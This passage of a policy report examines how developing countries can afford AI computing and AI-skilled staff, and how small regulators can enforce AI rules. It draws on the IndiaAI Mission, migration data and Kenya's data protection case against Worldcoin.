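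Rental prices also change. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in October that Indian AI companies had funding but were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. If such shortages raised rental prices by a quarter, the cluster at 5 per cent interest and 80 per cent use would become slightly cheaper than renting. A government should redo the calculation with a current quotation before signing a contract.

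Some people also cannot rent computing power at the advertised price, because cloud companies usually ask for an international bank card and few accept mobile money. Only 4.2 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, according to World Bank data that Manouan and colleagues cite. A government or university can avoid much of this problem by renting in bulk and letting its researchers apply for hours.

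Distance is a weaker reason to build locally. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements showing that a signal takes 74 to 84 milliseconds to travel from Africa to the large American cloud companies' servers and back, compared with 12 to 15 milliseconds from Europe and North America. Hardly anyone will notice the difference when a chatbot takes two seconds to answer. The delay matters more for live speech, but slow or unreliable local connections can matter more than distance.

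### Where the machines are

In June 2025, high-income countries hosted 77 per cent of the world's co-location data-centre capacity, meaning space that operators rent out to other companies. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent, according to the World Bank. High-income countries have 17 per cent of the world's people. The figures cover data centres in general, many of which have few or no GPUs, so they probably understate the gap in AI computing.

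Manouan and colleagues cite a count of up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries. Most were built for work such as weather forecasting. Senegal's Taouey has 48 Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 design, and Côte d'Ivoire's machine has 24 even older K80s. Morocco added about 20 A100s and 12 H100s to its Toubkal machine between 2022 and 2025. The study rates a single new Nvidia server at up to 144 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) and Toubkal before the upgrades at 3.15, but this exaggerates the difference because Nvidia's figure is for much less precise arithmetic. Older chips are still a handicap, since some techniques that make language models run efficiently don't work on them.

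Researchers mostly use whatever computing power they can get free. The UN Development Programme, working with Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions, concluded that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent had the computing power their projects needed. The other 95 per cent relied on Google's Colab service, which offers older GPUs free for a few hours a week, or newer ones to subscribers. The analysis covered up to 11,000 Zindi users, who may be younger and less well funded than AI researchers in general, so the true share with adequate access could be higher.

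Developing countries lack surprisingly little compute. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to 5 per cent of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. About 360 GPUs in use 80 per cent of the time could supply all 2.5 million hours, and renting those hours would cost $5.5 million a year. The Africa Green Compute Coalition, which the UN Development Programme leads, documented a larger demand of 7 million GPU-hours for training alone, which would take about 1,000 GPUs.

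Cassava's 12,000 GPUs could supply 84 million GPU-hours a year at the same rate of use, which is 12 times the coalition's figure. The estimates leave out much of the demand from businesses and from running models, and people may want more compute once they can get it. Still, Cassava will need many customers besides researchers if it builds everything it has announced.

### Announced, installed and used

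India has the best-documented public computing programme of any developing country. In March 2024, the cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Private companies buy the GPUs and bid to supply hours on them, and the government subsidises the price for start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

By mid-June 2025, the companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. A month later, the government told parliament it had "onboarded" 34,381, as Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reported. That total evidently included chips that suppliers had promised but not yet installed. The number onboarded reached 38,231 in March 2026, according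 to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency.

Users pay an average of about 65 rupees (72 US cents) an hour. The average lowest bid from suppliers was about 115 rupees, so the government covers a little over two-fifths of the cost. Demand has been weak despite the low price. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is less than 3 per cent of the hours that 38,231 GPUs could supply in a year. The total may leave out the companies building national models, which the government reported separately, and suppliers may have had other customers. Still, a senior official said in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*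 (2026).

Chips can go unused while start-ups complain that they can't get any, perhaps because the spare chips don't suit those start-ups. A company training a large model needs hundreds of the newest chips side by side for weeks, so spare hours on older chips at several suppliers are little use to it. A small company may not know how to apply, or may not want to wait for approval. In March, government entities had 78 of the 190 approved projects, more than any other group, and academics and researchers had 27.

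The government has responded by encouraging suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it also plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as people apply. If it bought every hour at the earlier average bid of 115 rupees, it would spend about 5,000 crore rupees, nearly half of the mission's budget. Buying in advance would move the risk of weak demand from suppliers to taxpayers.

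Taxpayers may recover some of the cost of subsidised compute when a company succeeds. India's government may take 1 to 2 per cent of the AI startup Sarvam in return for the subsidy, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At Sarvam's reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

Other programmes are harder to judge. Cassava's $720 million and 12,000 GPUs are still plans, and buyers can't yet compare its price or use with India's. In 2024, Brazil's government announced an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais over four years. The plan includes a supercomputer, but most of the money is for other things, such as business innovation, so the total is a poor guide to how much compute Brazilian researchers will get. Latam-GPT has much less money than any of these but has already produced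 a model, which is a good reason to look at what a programme has delivered as well as its budget. The model's release doesn't show that anyone uses it, though.

### Whether to build a national cluster

A national cluster is easiest to justify when demand for training is steady. A team that trains models all year can keep its chips busy, and it may struggle to rent several hundred at once during a shortage. Researchers also learn from failed experiments, which they are reluctant to run on borrowed computing time. The Senegalese group GalsenAI depended on compute from a start-up, Caytu, to build an open-source text-to-speech model for Wolof. A university with a guaranteed allocation of computing time can plan a three-year doctorate that relies on it.

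Secrecy is another argument for domestic computing power, since a tax authority or defence ministry may have data that it cannot send abroad. But this rarely justifies a large cluster, because one or two servers with eight GPUs each can run a good open-weight model for a single agency. The same servers could keep essential services going if a foreign supplier cut off access.

The first argument against a cluster is that its chips may sit idle. The cost table shows that this is the most expensive mistake, and India's experience suggests that a low price does not prevent it. Chips also lose value quickly. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that the performance per dollar of Nvidia chips had been improving by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a dollar spent five years from now will buy 3.7 times as much computing as a dollar spent today. At 15 per cent interest and 80 per cent use, an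 hour on a $60,000 GPU costs $4.46 instead of $3.27 if the chip is worth running for only three years.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026) argues that compute subsidies, which take more than 40 per cent of the IndiaAI budget, mostly buy access to compute a few years earlier, because global competition will make it cheaper anyway. Nobody else, however, has the same reason to collect speech and text in India's many languages. This is a persuasive case for putting additional money into data, but it is less persuasive for a research group that needs GPUs this year, during a shortage, and cannot use the data without them.

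Most governments can put off deciding whether to build a computing cluster, at little cost, by renting a block of GPU-hours for a year, sharing it among universities, ministries and start-ups, and publishing how much each group uses. A country whose researchers use 200,000 hours would have spent $440,000 and learned that it needs about 30 GPUs. If demand reaches several million hours and stays there, the government can use these records to support a loan request and to compare the cost of building alone with that of sharing a cluster with its neighbours.

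## Do AI employers and regulators compete for the same people?

AI employers and regulators compete for a small group of engineers who can adapt, test or secure AI models. Governments can fill most other jobs in AI oversight with people they already employ or can train within months. A regulator with 30 staff might need only four or five engineers, but without them it can't check a supplier's claims.

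### Which jobs overlap

The maternal health chatbot would involve at least six kinds of work. The training times below are rough estimates for someone who is moving from a related job and can learn from an experienced colleague.

| Job | Work on the chatbot | Other likely employers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation engineer | Fine-tunes the model and connects it to the national guidelines | Start-ups, banks, foreign companies | Years |
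| Evaluator | Designs tests and finds out why answers are wrong | The same | Years to lead a test, weeks to mark answers |
| Technical auditor | Compares logs, data and security with the supplier's claims | Banks, accounting firms | About a year for an IT auditor |
| Procurement officer | Writes the requirements and exit terms | Other ministries, some technology companies | Months |
| Lawyer | Drafts orders and defends them on appeal | Law firms | Months |
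| Inspector | Visits clinics and interviews staff | Few AI companies | Months |

Adaptation engineers and evaluators need nearly the same skills. Both run a model on thousands of questions, look for patterns in its mistakes and trace the mistakes to the data, the instructions or the model itself. The engineer at the developer then fixes the fault, while the evaluator at the regulator decides whether it is serious enough to stop the launch.

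The World Bank argues that governments often misjudge which talent they lack. They can't match private pay for frontier researchers, but they rarely need any. A ministry that adopts a finished tool mainly needs product managers, who turn users' needs into technical requirements and can judge a supplier's claims. A ministry that adapts a tool also needs data engineers and people who can connect it to government systems. The shortage is therefore smaller than governments often assume, but they still have to compete for data engineers.

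### What the migration figures show

In 2022, about three highly skilled LinkedIn members left Nigeria for each one who arrived, according to the World Bank's 2025 report on digital trends. The ratio was 3.4 in Bangladesh, 2.9 in India and 2.6 in Pakistan, but only 1.3 in Kenya and 1.1 in Indonesia. The ratios cover skilled people in general, and they don't show what share of the workforce leaves. If 300 engineers left and 100 arrived, the ratio would be the same in a country with a thousand engineers as in one with a million, but the loss would matter far more in the smaller workforce.

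Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50,460 leading AI authors and inventors in India in 2025, second only to the United States among the countries it covers. Their net outflow averaged about 17, which the chart's label suggests is a monthly figure. If so, India lost about 200 of them over the year, or 0.4 per cent. LinkedIn data in the same report show that arrivals and departures of AI workers were nearly equal in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.

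The losses are much heavier among top researchers. In 2022, 7 per cent of the world's most elite AI researchers came from India and almost none worked there, according to the World Bank. These researchers are the best placed to lead a laboratory or train evaluators.

The data are weakest for the countries with the fewest engineers. Stanford HAI's count of authors and inventors leaves out Africa, and low-income countries have less than 1 per cent of the world's information technology specialists. Migration figures also miss people who stay at home and work remotely for a foreign company. These workers still spend their wages locally, but a regulator that wants to hire them has to compete with a foreign salary.

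### What a ten-person team costs

Under the pay matrix that India's central government adopted in 2016, a government scientist starts on basic pay of 56,100 rupees a month. Suppose a technical team has six people at that level, three seniors on 67,700 rupees and a head on 123,100. Their basic pay comes to 662,800 rupees a month. If allowances and pension costs double this, the team costs about 15.9 million rupees a year, or $177,000.

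The private and foreign salaries below are assumptions. A government should replace them with the offers that its own candidates have accepted elsewhere.

| Employer | Average cost per person | Ten people for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Indian government | $17,700 | $177,000 |
| Indian private company (assumed) | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Foreign company hiring remotely (assumed) | $90,000 | $900,000 |

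India can afford a team of ten. Even at the foreign rate, the team would cost only slightly more than the $825,000 of computing power for one training run of a national model with 30 billion weights, and would take about 0.4 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget.

Public pay rules are the harder problem. The World Bank lists rigid job classifications, slow recruitment and compressed pay scales among the obstacles to hiring technical staff. A ministry that offers a young engineer $90,000 may be paying more than its most senior official earns, and other staff will question the difference.

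Cost is also a concern for small states. The same team at foreign pay would cost Barbados at least $3 per resident a year, compared with less than a tenth of a cent in India. Barbados would do better to hire two or three strong engineers and contract out the rest.

A government may not have to match foreign pay in full. *Pakistan's AI Paradox*, from the Pakistani policy institute SDPI, cites a large wage gap as one reason skilled people leave, along with poor technology infrastructure and a preference for importing technology over developing it. An engineer might accept less money for a guaranteed allocation of GPU-hours, good colleagues and the power to reject a bad system. Granting that power costs nothing, and the World Bank finds that governments tend to get much better results when they give their digital teams authority over AI procurement.

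### How shortages compound

If a tenth of a team leaves each year, about seven in ten recruits are still there after three years, compared with about four in ten if a quarter leaves each year. A junior engineer might need roughly three years before training others, so the team with higher turnover has far fewer people to teach its next recruits and spends more of its time hiring.

Universities have the same difficulty. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, observe that many universities in developing countries now offer AI courses but lack specialised lecturers, advanced computing and up-to-date curricula. In a survey cited by the World Bank, 40 per cent of the African universities surveyed had not updated their computing curricula in more than five years. Companies could train graduates themselves, but many hold back because competitors might then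 hire them.

A regulator without engineers has to rely on what companies tell it. In July 2026 the UN scientific panel noted that developers still run many of the safety assessments of their own systems (The Next Web, 2026). Suppose the chatbot's supplier reports that 95 per cent of its answers are correct. A lawyer can ask for the test results, but an evaluator would also ask whether the questions were in English, whether the supplier had used them in training, and whether any of the wrong answers were about bleeding. A supplier that expects those questions is more likely to test properly.

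### What emigration takes and gives back

IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries*, a review of two decades of research, concludes that the emigration of educated people raises incomes in most poor countries. A country therefore doesn't necessarily lose income when engineers it educated leave. Migrants send money home, connect local companies with foreign customers and sometimes return with new skills. In the IT sector, returnees helped local industries grow.

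The chance to emigrate also encourages people to study. After the United States expanded visas for nurses, so many Filipinos trained as nurses that the number of licensed nurses in the Philippines rose, even though many left. The number rose because nursing schools could expand. If a university can't find anyone to teach machine learning, it may produce few engineers even if it has plenty of applicants.

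The gains also go to different people from those who bear the loss. Remittances help families pay for food, schooling and small businesses, but they don't replace an evaluator who leaves the health regulator. The review's model measures income, so it can show a net gain for a country even when a public office loses the only person who knew how to test an AI system. The review acknowledges that data by occupation are scarce, and that losing IT specialists may have very different effects from losing doctors.

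Skilled emigration is most worrying for small islands. In many of them, more than 70 per cent of highly educated people have moved to richer countries. In the model, skilled emigration lowers incomes by more than 2 per cent in six small countries, including Barbados and Mauritius.

Emigrants can still do some of a regulator's work. A Ghanaian engineer in London can review a test plan, mark answers in Twi or teach a weekly online class. People in Accra with remote jobs can do the same. A regulator would have to pay them and check that they don't work for the company it is examining. It would also need someone on staff who can understand their advice and act on it.

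### Certificates and careers

Morocco aims to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030, according to Boechat. The same plan aims to create 50,000 direct and indirect jobs. Even if people from the programme filled all those jobs, three out of four trainees would have to use their training in another job or abroad. The training could still be worthwhile, since a nurse who learns to recognise a chatbot's bad answers makes it safer to use. But that nurse and a machine-learning engineer would count equally towards the target, so reaching it would be weak evidence that Morocco had enough evaluators.

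India's training platform for officials, iGOT Karmayogi, has more than 15 million registered users and over 4,000 courses. Course completion counts towards an official's annual appraisal, which encourages officials to finish courses but makes the number of completions a poor measure of what they learned. The World Bank says there is little evidence on which ways of training civil servants work best.

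One randomised trial in Pakistan found that a short AI course made deputy ministers more supportive of using AI in policy and more likely to allocate money to digitalisation. Their subordinates became more supportive too, without any training. Such training may also make officials easier to sell to, so a better test for regulators would be whether trained officials turn down weak proposals more often.

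Programmes are easier to compare by the cost of each person who ends up doing the intended job:

Cost per person retained = cost per trainee / share still in the intended job after three years

In a hypothetical example, a $500 online course that leads 2 per cent of its students to jobs as evaluators costs $25,000 per evaluator retained. A $20,000 fellowship that keeps 70 per cent of its fellows in such jobs costs about $28,600 per evaluator. A cheap course can therefore be a costly way to find an evaluator, and a programme should track its graduates for several years.

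Research communities offer deeper training to fewer people. The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual gathering of African machine-learning researchers, and Masakhane is a network that builds language technology for African languages. Members learn by working on real problems with more experienced researchers. Masakhane's published datasets stay available when the people who made them move abroad, which preserves part of the investment. University centres can do similar work if they have lecturers and steady access to computing power.

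AI Safety Asia meets a different need by training civil servants. Its courses suit the lawyers, procurement officers and policy staff who can learn their part within months. The contracts these officials handle a year later are a better measure of success than attendance, particularly whether the officials ask suppliers for test results in local languages and receive them.

A regulator can get senior engineers quickly by borrowing them. A university lecturer on a one-year secondment can train the regulator's junior staff and does not need a permanent post. An engineer seconded from an AI company may know more about current systems, but should not examine products made by that company or its competitors. In both cases, the regulator loses the visitor's knowledge at the end of the year unless it has assigned someone to learn from them.

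A shared technical unit is probably the best permanent arrangement for a small government. The health regulator, the data protection authority and the central bank might each have too little work for one AI engineer, and an engineer working alone has nobody to learn from. Five engineers in one unit could serve all three. But the unit should not also build AI for ministries, because its evaluators would then be judging their colleagues' work. If a country has too few engineers for separate teams, an outside expert can review the systems the unit builds.

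According to the World Bank, governments that have built digital capacity have often set up agencies outside the ordinary civil service rules, or let experienced people join mid-career or on contract. A special pay scale works best for a short list of jobs, such as lead evaluator and security engineer. If every department can claim that its staff are AI specialists, the scale will soon become a general pay rise and will not help governments keep their engineers.

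### How far AI tools can stretch a small team

In British government trials that the World Bank cites, AI coding assistants saved technical staff an average of 56 minutes a day, and Microsoft 365 Copilot saved civil servants 26 minutes. For a team of ten technical staff, that saving is equivalent to slightly more than one extra engineer. Coding agents have improved much since those trials, so a skilled team can probably save more now.

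A small regulator could use these tools to translate complaints, summarise a supplier's documents, write test software and generate thousands of questions for a chatbot. They make some individual tasks much faster. A tool at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court takes five seconds to assess whether an appeal raises an issue of general importance, which used to take an official 40 minutes.

Someone still has to find out how often the tool is wrong. Suppose an official checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be only about 5 per cent, so the rate is probably below 1 per cent. At 40 minutes a case, the check takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. A court with tens of thousands of appeals recovers that time almost at once. A regulator that handles 400 complaints a year would save very little, and it would have to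 repeat much of the check for each language and each major change to the model.

The checker also needs to know the subject well enough to do the task without the tool. A junior official may accept a fluent summary that leaves out the one failed safety test, so AI tools help an office with experienced evaluators more than an office without them. If managers use the tools to replace junior posts, they can also reduce the supply of experienced evaluators, because people learn the work in those posts.

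Staff will use AI whether or not their employer has planned for it. The World Bank reports that in a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI tools at work and only 9 per cent had received guidance. None of the low-income countries in the Bank's own survey of governments had enterprise licences for generative AI. An inspector who pastes a patient's complaint into a free chatbot may be sending it to the company under investigation. A model on the regulator's own server avoids that risk. The regulator should also avoid relying on a supplier's model to judge that supplier's product.

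## Can regulators with small budgets enforce AI rules?

A regulator with a small budget can enforce AI rules in a few well-chosen cases a year, mostly by stopping a harmful use inside the country. It can't supervise every system, and it will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no local assets. Even a clear case can be slow. Kenya's data protection office took almost four years to get one foreign company to delete data it had collected unlawfully.

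### From complaint to appeal

If a woman is harmed after following the maternal health chatbot's advice, the regulator first has to learn that AI was involved, and the woman herself may not know. The World Bank describes a widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government AI system mistook her late husband, a street vendor, for a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later uncovered thousands of similar cases. Almost all of the 121 economies in one World Bank database have a data protection law, but only 43 require organisations to tell people about automated decisions.

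A regulator that waits for complaints will probably miss the people with the least power. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes a household in Amman where a domestic worker may not know that a camera streams to someone's phone, and could not name an authority to complain to. It also cites interviews with 26 migrant domestic workers in China who could not in practice use the enforcement procedures in the data protection law. A compulsory register of AI systems in health, welfare and policing, which a clerk could keep without an engineer, would help the regulator find some of these people without a complaint.

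The regulator then needs the legal power to demand the supplier's records and to penalise a refusal. Suppliers often claim trade secrecy, and the World Bank warns that digital trade agreements increasingly protect source code and algorithms from disclosure. For the chatbot, the log of its messages to the patient matters more than the source code, and the ministry can secure access to that log in its contract.

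To test the AI, the regulator needs access to the version the patient used, as well as native speakers to mark its answers. It then has to hear the company's side, decide which rule the company broke, and write down its reasons. If it skips the hearing, it can lose on appeal even with sound evidence.

Penalties work best against organizations within the regulator's reach. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million, but according to the World Bank, the fine remains unenforced and the company has not deleted the data. By contrast, an order to a domestic health ministry to switch off its chatbot takes effect at once.

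The working days below are rough estimates for one contested case about the chatbot.

| Step | Legal power needed | Main staff | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the system | Compulsory register, right to inspect | Inspector | 5 |
| Getting information | Right to demand records, penalty for refusal | Lawyer, technical auditor | 15 |
| Testing | Right to use the system under test conditions | Evaluators | 40 |
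| Deciding | Right to issue a binding order | Lawyer, evaluator | 15 |
| Penalising | Right to suspend, fine or order deletion | Lawyer, inspector | 10 |
| Surviving an appeal | Right to defend the order in court | Lawyers | 60 |

The total is 145 days, with more spent on the appeal than on testing. If the supplier agrees to fix the fault after seeing the test results, the regulator saves up to 85 days, so most cases should end in a settlement.

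### Kenya and Worldcoin

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project run by Tools for Humanity, a company with American and German arms. It scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb, to prove that each account belonged to a real person, and gave them digital tokens in return. Kenya dealt with it under data protection law, but the regulator faced an unfamiliar technology and data stored abroad, as it would with a foreign AI product.

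The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner learned of the scans in March 2022, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). In April it asked the company for its legal basis. In June it received an assessment of the privacy risks, found the assessment inadequate, and told the company to restrict its data processing for 60 days or until the company could show a lawful basis, whichever came later. The company paused the scans but kept its app running, and called the delay disproportionate.

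On 14 September 2022, the company's lawyers told the office that their clients would go ahead with processing despite the directive. The next day, the office issued a certificate of registration to the German arm.

In May 2023 the office ordered the company to stop collecting data. That summer thousands of people still went to a Nairobi conference centre to have their eyes scanned in exchange for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). The government halted the scanning within days. In August the High Court barred the company from collecting more data or using the data it already had, and in September the office cancelled its registration.

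In *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024), Justice Kanyi Kimondo of the High Court of Kenya granted the regulator's request to order the company to preserve its biometric data, which was already in the United States, Italy and South Africa. But he also criticised the regulator's "laxity" in registering the company without proper checks, and called the regulator's later actions "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence". In June 2024, after the public prosecutor closed the criminal case, the company announced that it would return to Kenya, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

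Five Kenyan organisations secured the final result through a lawsuit they filed in August 2023. They included the Law Society of Kenya and the Katiba Institute, which campaigns for constitutional rights. The company argued that they should have complained to the regulator first, but Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected this because the law lets only the people whose data is at stake do so. She also rejected its objection that the groups had delivered the court papers to its agents in Kenya instead of sending them abroad. In May 2025 she ruled that the company had collected the data without an adequate risk assessment and without valid consent, because the tokens had induced people to agree. She gave it seven days to delete the data under the regulator's supervision.

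The regulator confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). That was more than eight months after the judgment and 46 months after the office first learned of the scans. The court did not impose a fine, and each side paid its own legal costs. The public has to rely on the regulator's confirmation, because nobody in Nairobi can easily check for copies on servers in three other countries.

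The worst mistake in the case, registering a company under investigation, had little to do with money or technical skill. The office could have refused the certificate in September 2022 if its registration staff had read the investigators' correspondence. A rule against such registrations would cost almost nothing.

Kenya's government also had local operations it could stop, because the company needed Orbs and local agents to operate them in shopping malls. Many AI regulators will lack this advantage, because a chatbot that people reach over the internet needs no such devices or agents.

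### What regulators have to spend

The World Bank asked consumer protection and data protection authorities whether they had enough money to handle complaints, investigate, hire staff and run training. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that they had enough, compared with 15 per cent in high-income countries. Agencies in rich and poor countries alike have a reason to call their budgets too small, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure.

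A second World Bank survey, in 2025, compared data protection in 53 economies with the minimum that the Bank considers necessary for safe and trustworthy markets. It scored laws, institutions and enforcement separately. Economies in every income group fell short on implementation and enforcement, even where their laws were robust. The scores are based on the regulators' own answers, which may be too favorable, and most of the economies were in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Europe or Central Asia. Still, the result suggests that more money alone won't close the gap, since rich countries also fell short.

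Kenya's data protection office had a mid-sized budget of 860.3 million shillings in the year to June 2025, or about $6.7 million at 129 shillings to the dollar, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. It spent 204.8 million shillings on staff, a quarter of its expenses. The auditors noted that two employees with disabilities made up about 2 per cent of the workforce, which implies roughly 100 staff at an average cost of about $16,000 each.

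Those staff received 2,071 complaints during the year and reported resolving all but 83. They also registered 6,965 organisations and reviewed 76 assessments of privacy risks. If every complaint took 145 days of staff time, as a contested AI case does, the office would need more than 1,300 people. At Kenyan pay, one such case costs about $10,500 in staff time, so the office could afford several if it settled nearly everything else quickly. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the office has issued 184 compensation orders from 9,061 complaints since the 2019 data protection law, or about one for every fifty complaints.

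Fines do not pay for any of this. The office collected 754,454 shillings (about $5,800) in fines and penalties that year, while registration fees brought in 57.2 million shillings, 76 times as much. Fees are the steadier source, and they don't give a regulator a financial reason to punish companies. The office's annual report also gives inconsistent figures for penalty notices, seven in one place and 20 in another.

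The 2025 to 2029 plan of Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner would cost 12.64 billion shillings, according to the Kenya News Agency (2025). That averages nearly three times the office's 2024/25 budget each year. The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said that the "resource envelope is becoming narrower" and that the office would seek outside funding for particular projects. The office also lists losing staff to industry among its main risks.

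### Copying the form of a regulator

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for reforms that copy what a successful institution looks like without copying what it does. A government can pass a model AI law, open an office and win approval from donors and investors, even if the office never completes a case. The researchers also warn that a weak organisation can break down when it takes on a strong one's tasks too early. Its staff then learn to fill in the forms and leave the difficult work undone.

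International scoring can encourage countries to pass laws without making sure they reach people. Albayaydh and Flechais examine the most widely used model for rating national cybersecurity capacity, which has been applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors score a country largely through workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, and donors use the results to decide where to spend. A country can raise its score by passing a data protection law, whether or not households have heard of it. Albayaydh and Flechais draw mainly on fieldwork in Jordanian homes, so they can show how a law can fail to reach people but not how often this happens.

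A law that the state can't yet enforce may still be worth having, because it gives a new office a legal claim on the budget and gives citizens rights they can take to court. Kenya's experience supports both points. In the office's early days, Kassait asked the Treasury for 50 million shillings and received 11 million, according to The Standard. Even if the 11 million covered only part of a year, the office's budget has since grown many times over. When the office let Worldcoin register, the five organisations could still use the 2019 law against the company.

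But the law's usefulness depended on courts willing to hear the groups and lawyers able to bring the case. Where courts are slow or defer to the government, a law that regulators don't enforce does much less. A government can avoid rules that exist only on paper by delaying each duty until a named office has the staff and money to check compliance. Parliament can then ask each year how many demands for information the office issued and how many companies answered.

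### What each kind of rule asks of the state

The World Bank lists six economies outside the European Union that have passed economy-wide AI laws: Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan and Viet Nam in 2025, and Uzbekistan in 2026. Viet Nam's law sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, and sets stricter duties for riskier ones. Brazil's bill would ban manipulative systems, social scoring and real-time biometric identification, but it was still pending in mid-2026.

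| Design | Example and legal status | What the state must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad risk-based law | Viet Nam, passed in 2025; Brazil, still a bill in mid-2026 | Classify systems, review assessments, run or coordinate an authority | Needs the most staff and detailed technical standards |
| Existing sector regulators | United Kingdom, under a 2023 policy paper with no general AI law | Give each regulator AI expertise and settle overlaps | Leaves gaps where no regulator exists |
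| Voluntary standards | International standards, binding only where a law or contract adopts them | Choose standards and check claims of compliance | No penalty for ignoring them |

Even the EU has found the broad approach hard to implement. In June 2026 it postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. A developing country that copied these duties now could end up enforcing them before the EU does, without the standards that tell companies how to comply. The World Bank considers it too early to recommend such laws to all developing countries.

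Using existing regulators is cheaper at first because they already have powers, inspectors and relationships with companies. A medicines regulator can treat a diagnostic tool as a medical device, and a central bank can examine a lender's credit model. But each regulator needs some AI expertise. The World Bank reports that British regulators studied by the Alan Turing Institute, in fields such as health, finance and competition, shared problems including limited knowledge of AI and weak coordination. This strengthens the case for one technical unit that serves all regulators. A welfare office that uses AI to choose who gets grain may have no outside regulator, so a government that relies on existing regulators has to assign one.

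Standards bodies have published or are developing more than 800 voluntary AI standards, which can be more useful than a vague law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute, but that a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. Governments can fix this in their own purchases by requiring suppliers to follow the standards. Peru's AI decree, for instance, requires public bodies to follow technical standards on information security when they use AI.

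Japan's AI law carries no penalties for private companies and relies on guidance, requests for information and public criticism. This may work on companies that value their standing with the Japanese government. Public criticism from a small country's regulator is much less of a threat to a foreign supplier with a few hundred customers there.

Most low-income countries would probably do best to combine existing regulators, standards written into public contracts, and a short law that supplies any missing powers. A middle-income country such as Brazil, with more staff and a larger market, can reasonably attempt a broader law.

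### Regulating through other organisations

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed in 2006 that states with little capacity should regulate through networks. In his earlier work, a regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher penalties if a company resists. A weak state may be unable to impose the harsher penalties, so Braithwaite suggested that it respond to resistance by bringing in partners, such as an NGO, a professional body or a foreign authority, that the company must also deal with.

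The Worldcoin case followed this pattern, though mostly by accident. For the chatbot, a midwives' association could collect examples of dangerous advice and threaten to tell its members to stop using the product. The supplier would take that threat seriously, and the regulator would need only a few meetings.

Foreign regulators can supply evidence that a small office could not gather itself. More than 130 data protection authorities belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, which set up a working group on enforcement in 2021. The group's first meeting led to a joint investigation of Clearview AI by the Australian and British authorities. A small office can build on findings like these if it checks that the company did the same thing in the office's own country.

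The main danger is capture, in which a partner comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Auditors usually get their fees from the companies they audit. NGOs may take money from technology companies, or choose cases that interest their foreign donors. A foreign authority will put its own residents first, and perhaps its own companies. The World Bank similarly warns that regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, can let companies shape the rules if the regulator is passive.

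Outsourcing also shifts costs to companies. Kenya's office fell slightly short of its target of 50 audits in 2024/25, saying that some private companies could not afford its accredited auditors. A regulator can limit both problems by choosing the auditor itself, charging companies according to their size and repeating a few randomly chosen audits. It should also require its partners to publish their funding, and make the final decision itself.

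### The smallest regulator that could work

The regulator should first have the power to require registration of AI systems used in a short list of sensitive areas, such as health care, welfare, policing and credit. It should be able to demand records and access for testing by a fixed date, and to suspend a system if the supplier refuses. It also needs the power to order a temporary stop while it investigates, because a final order may come after the harm is done or the data has left the country. Every foreign supplier of a registered system should have to name a local representative who can receive legal papers. The law should also let organisations complain on behalf of people who can't do so themselves. With such a rule, the Kenyan groups would not have had to argue the point in court.

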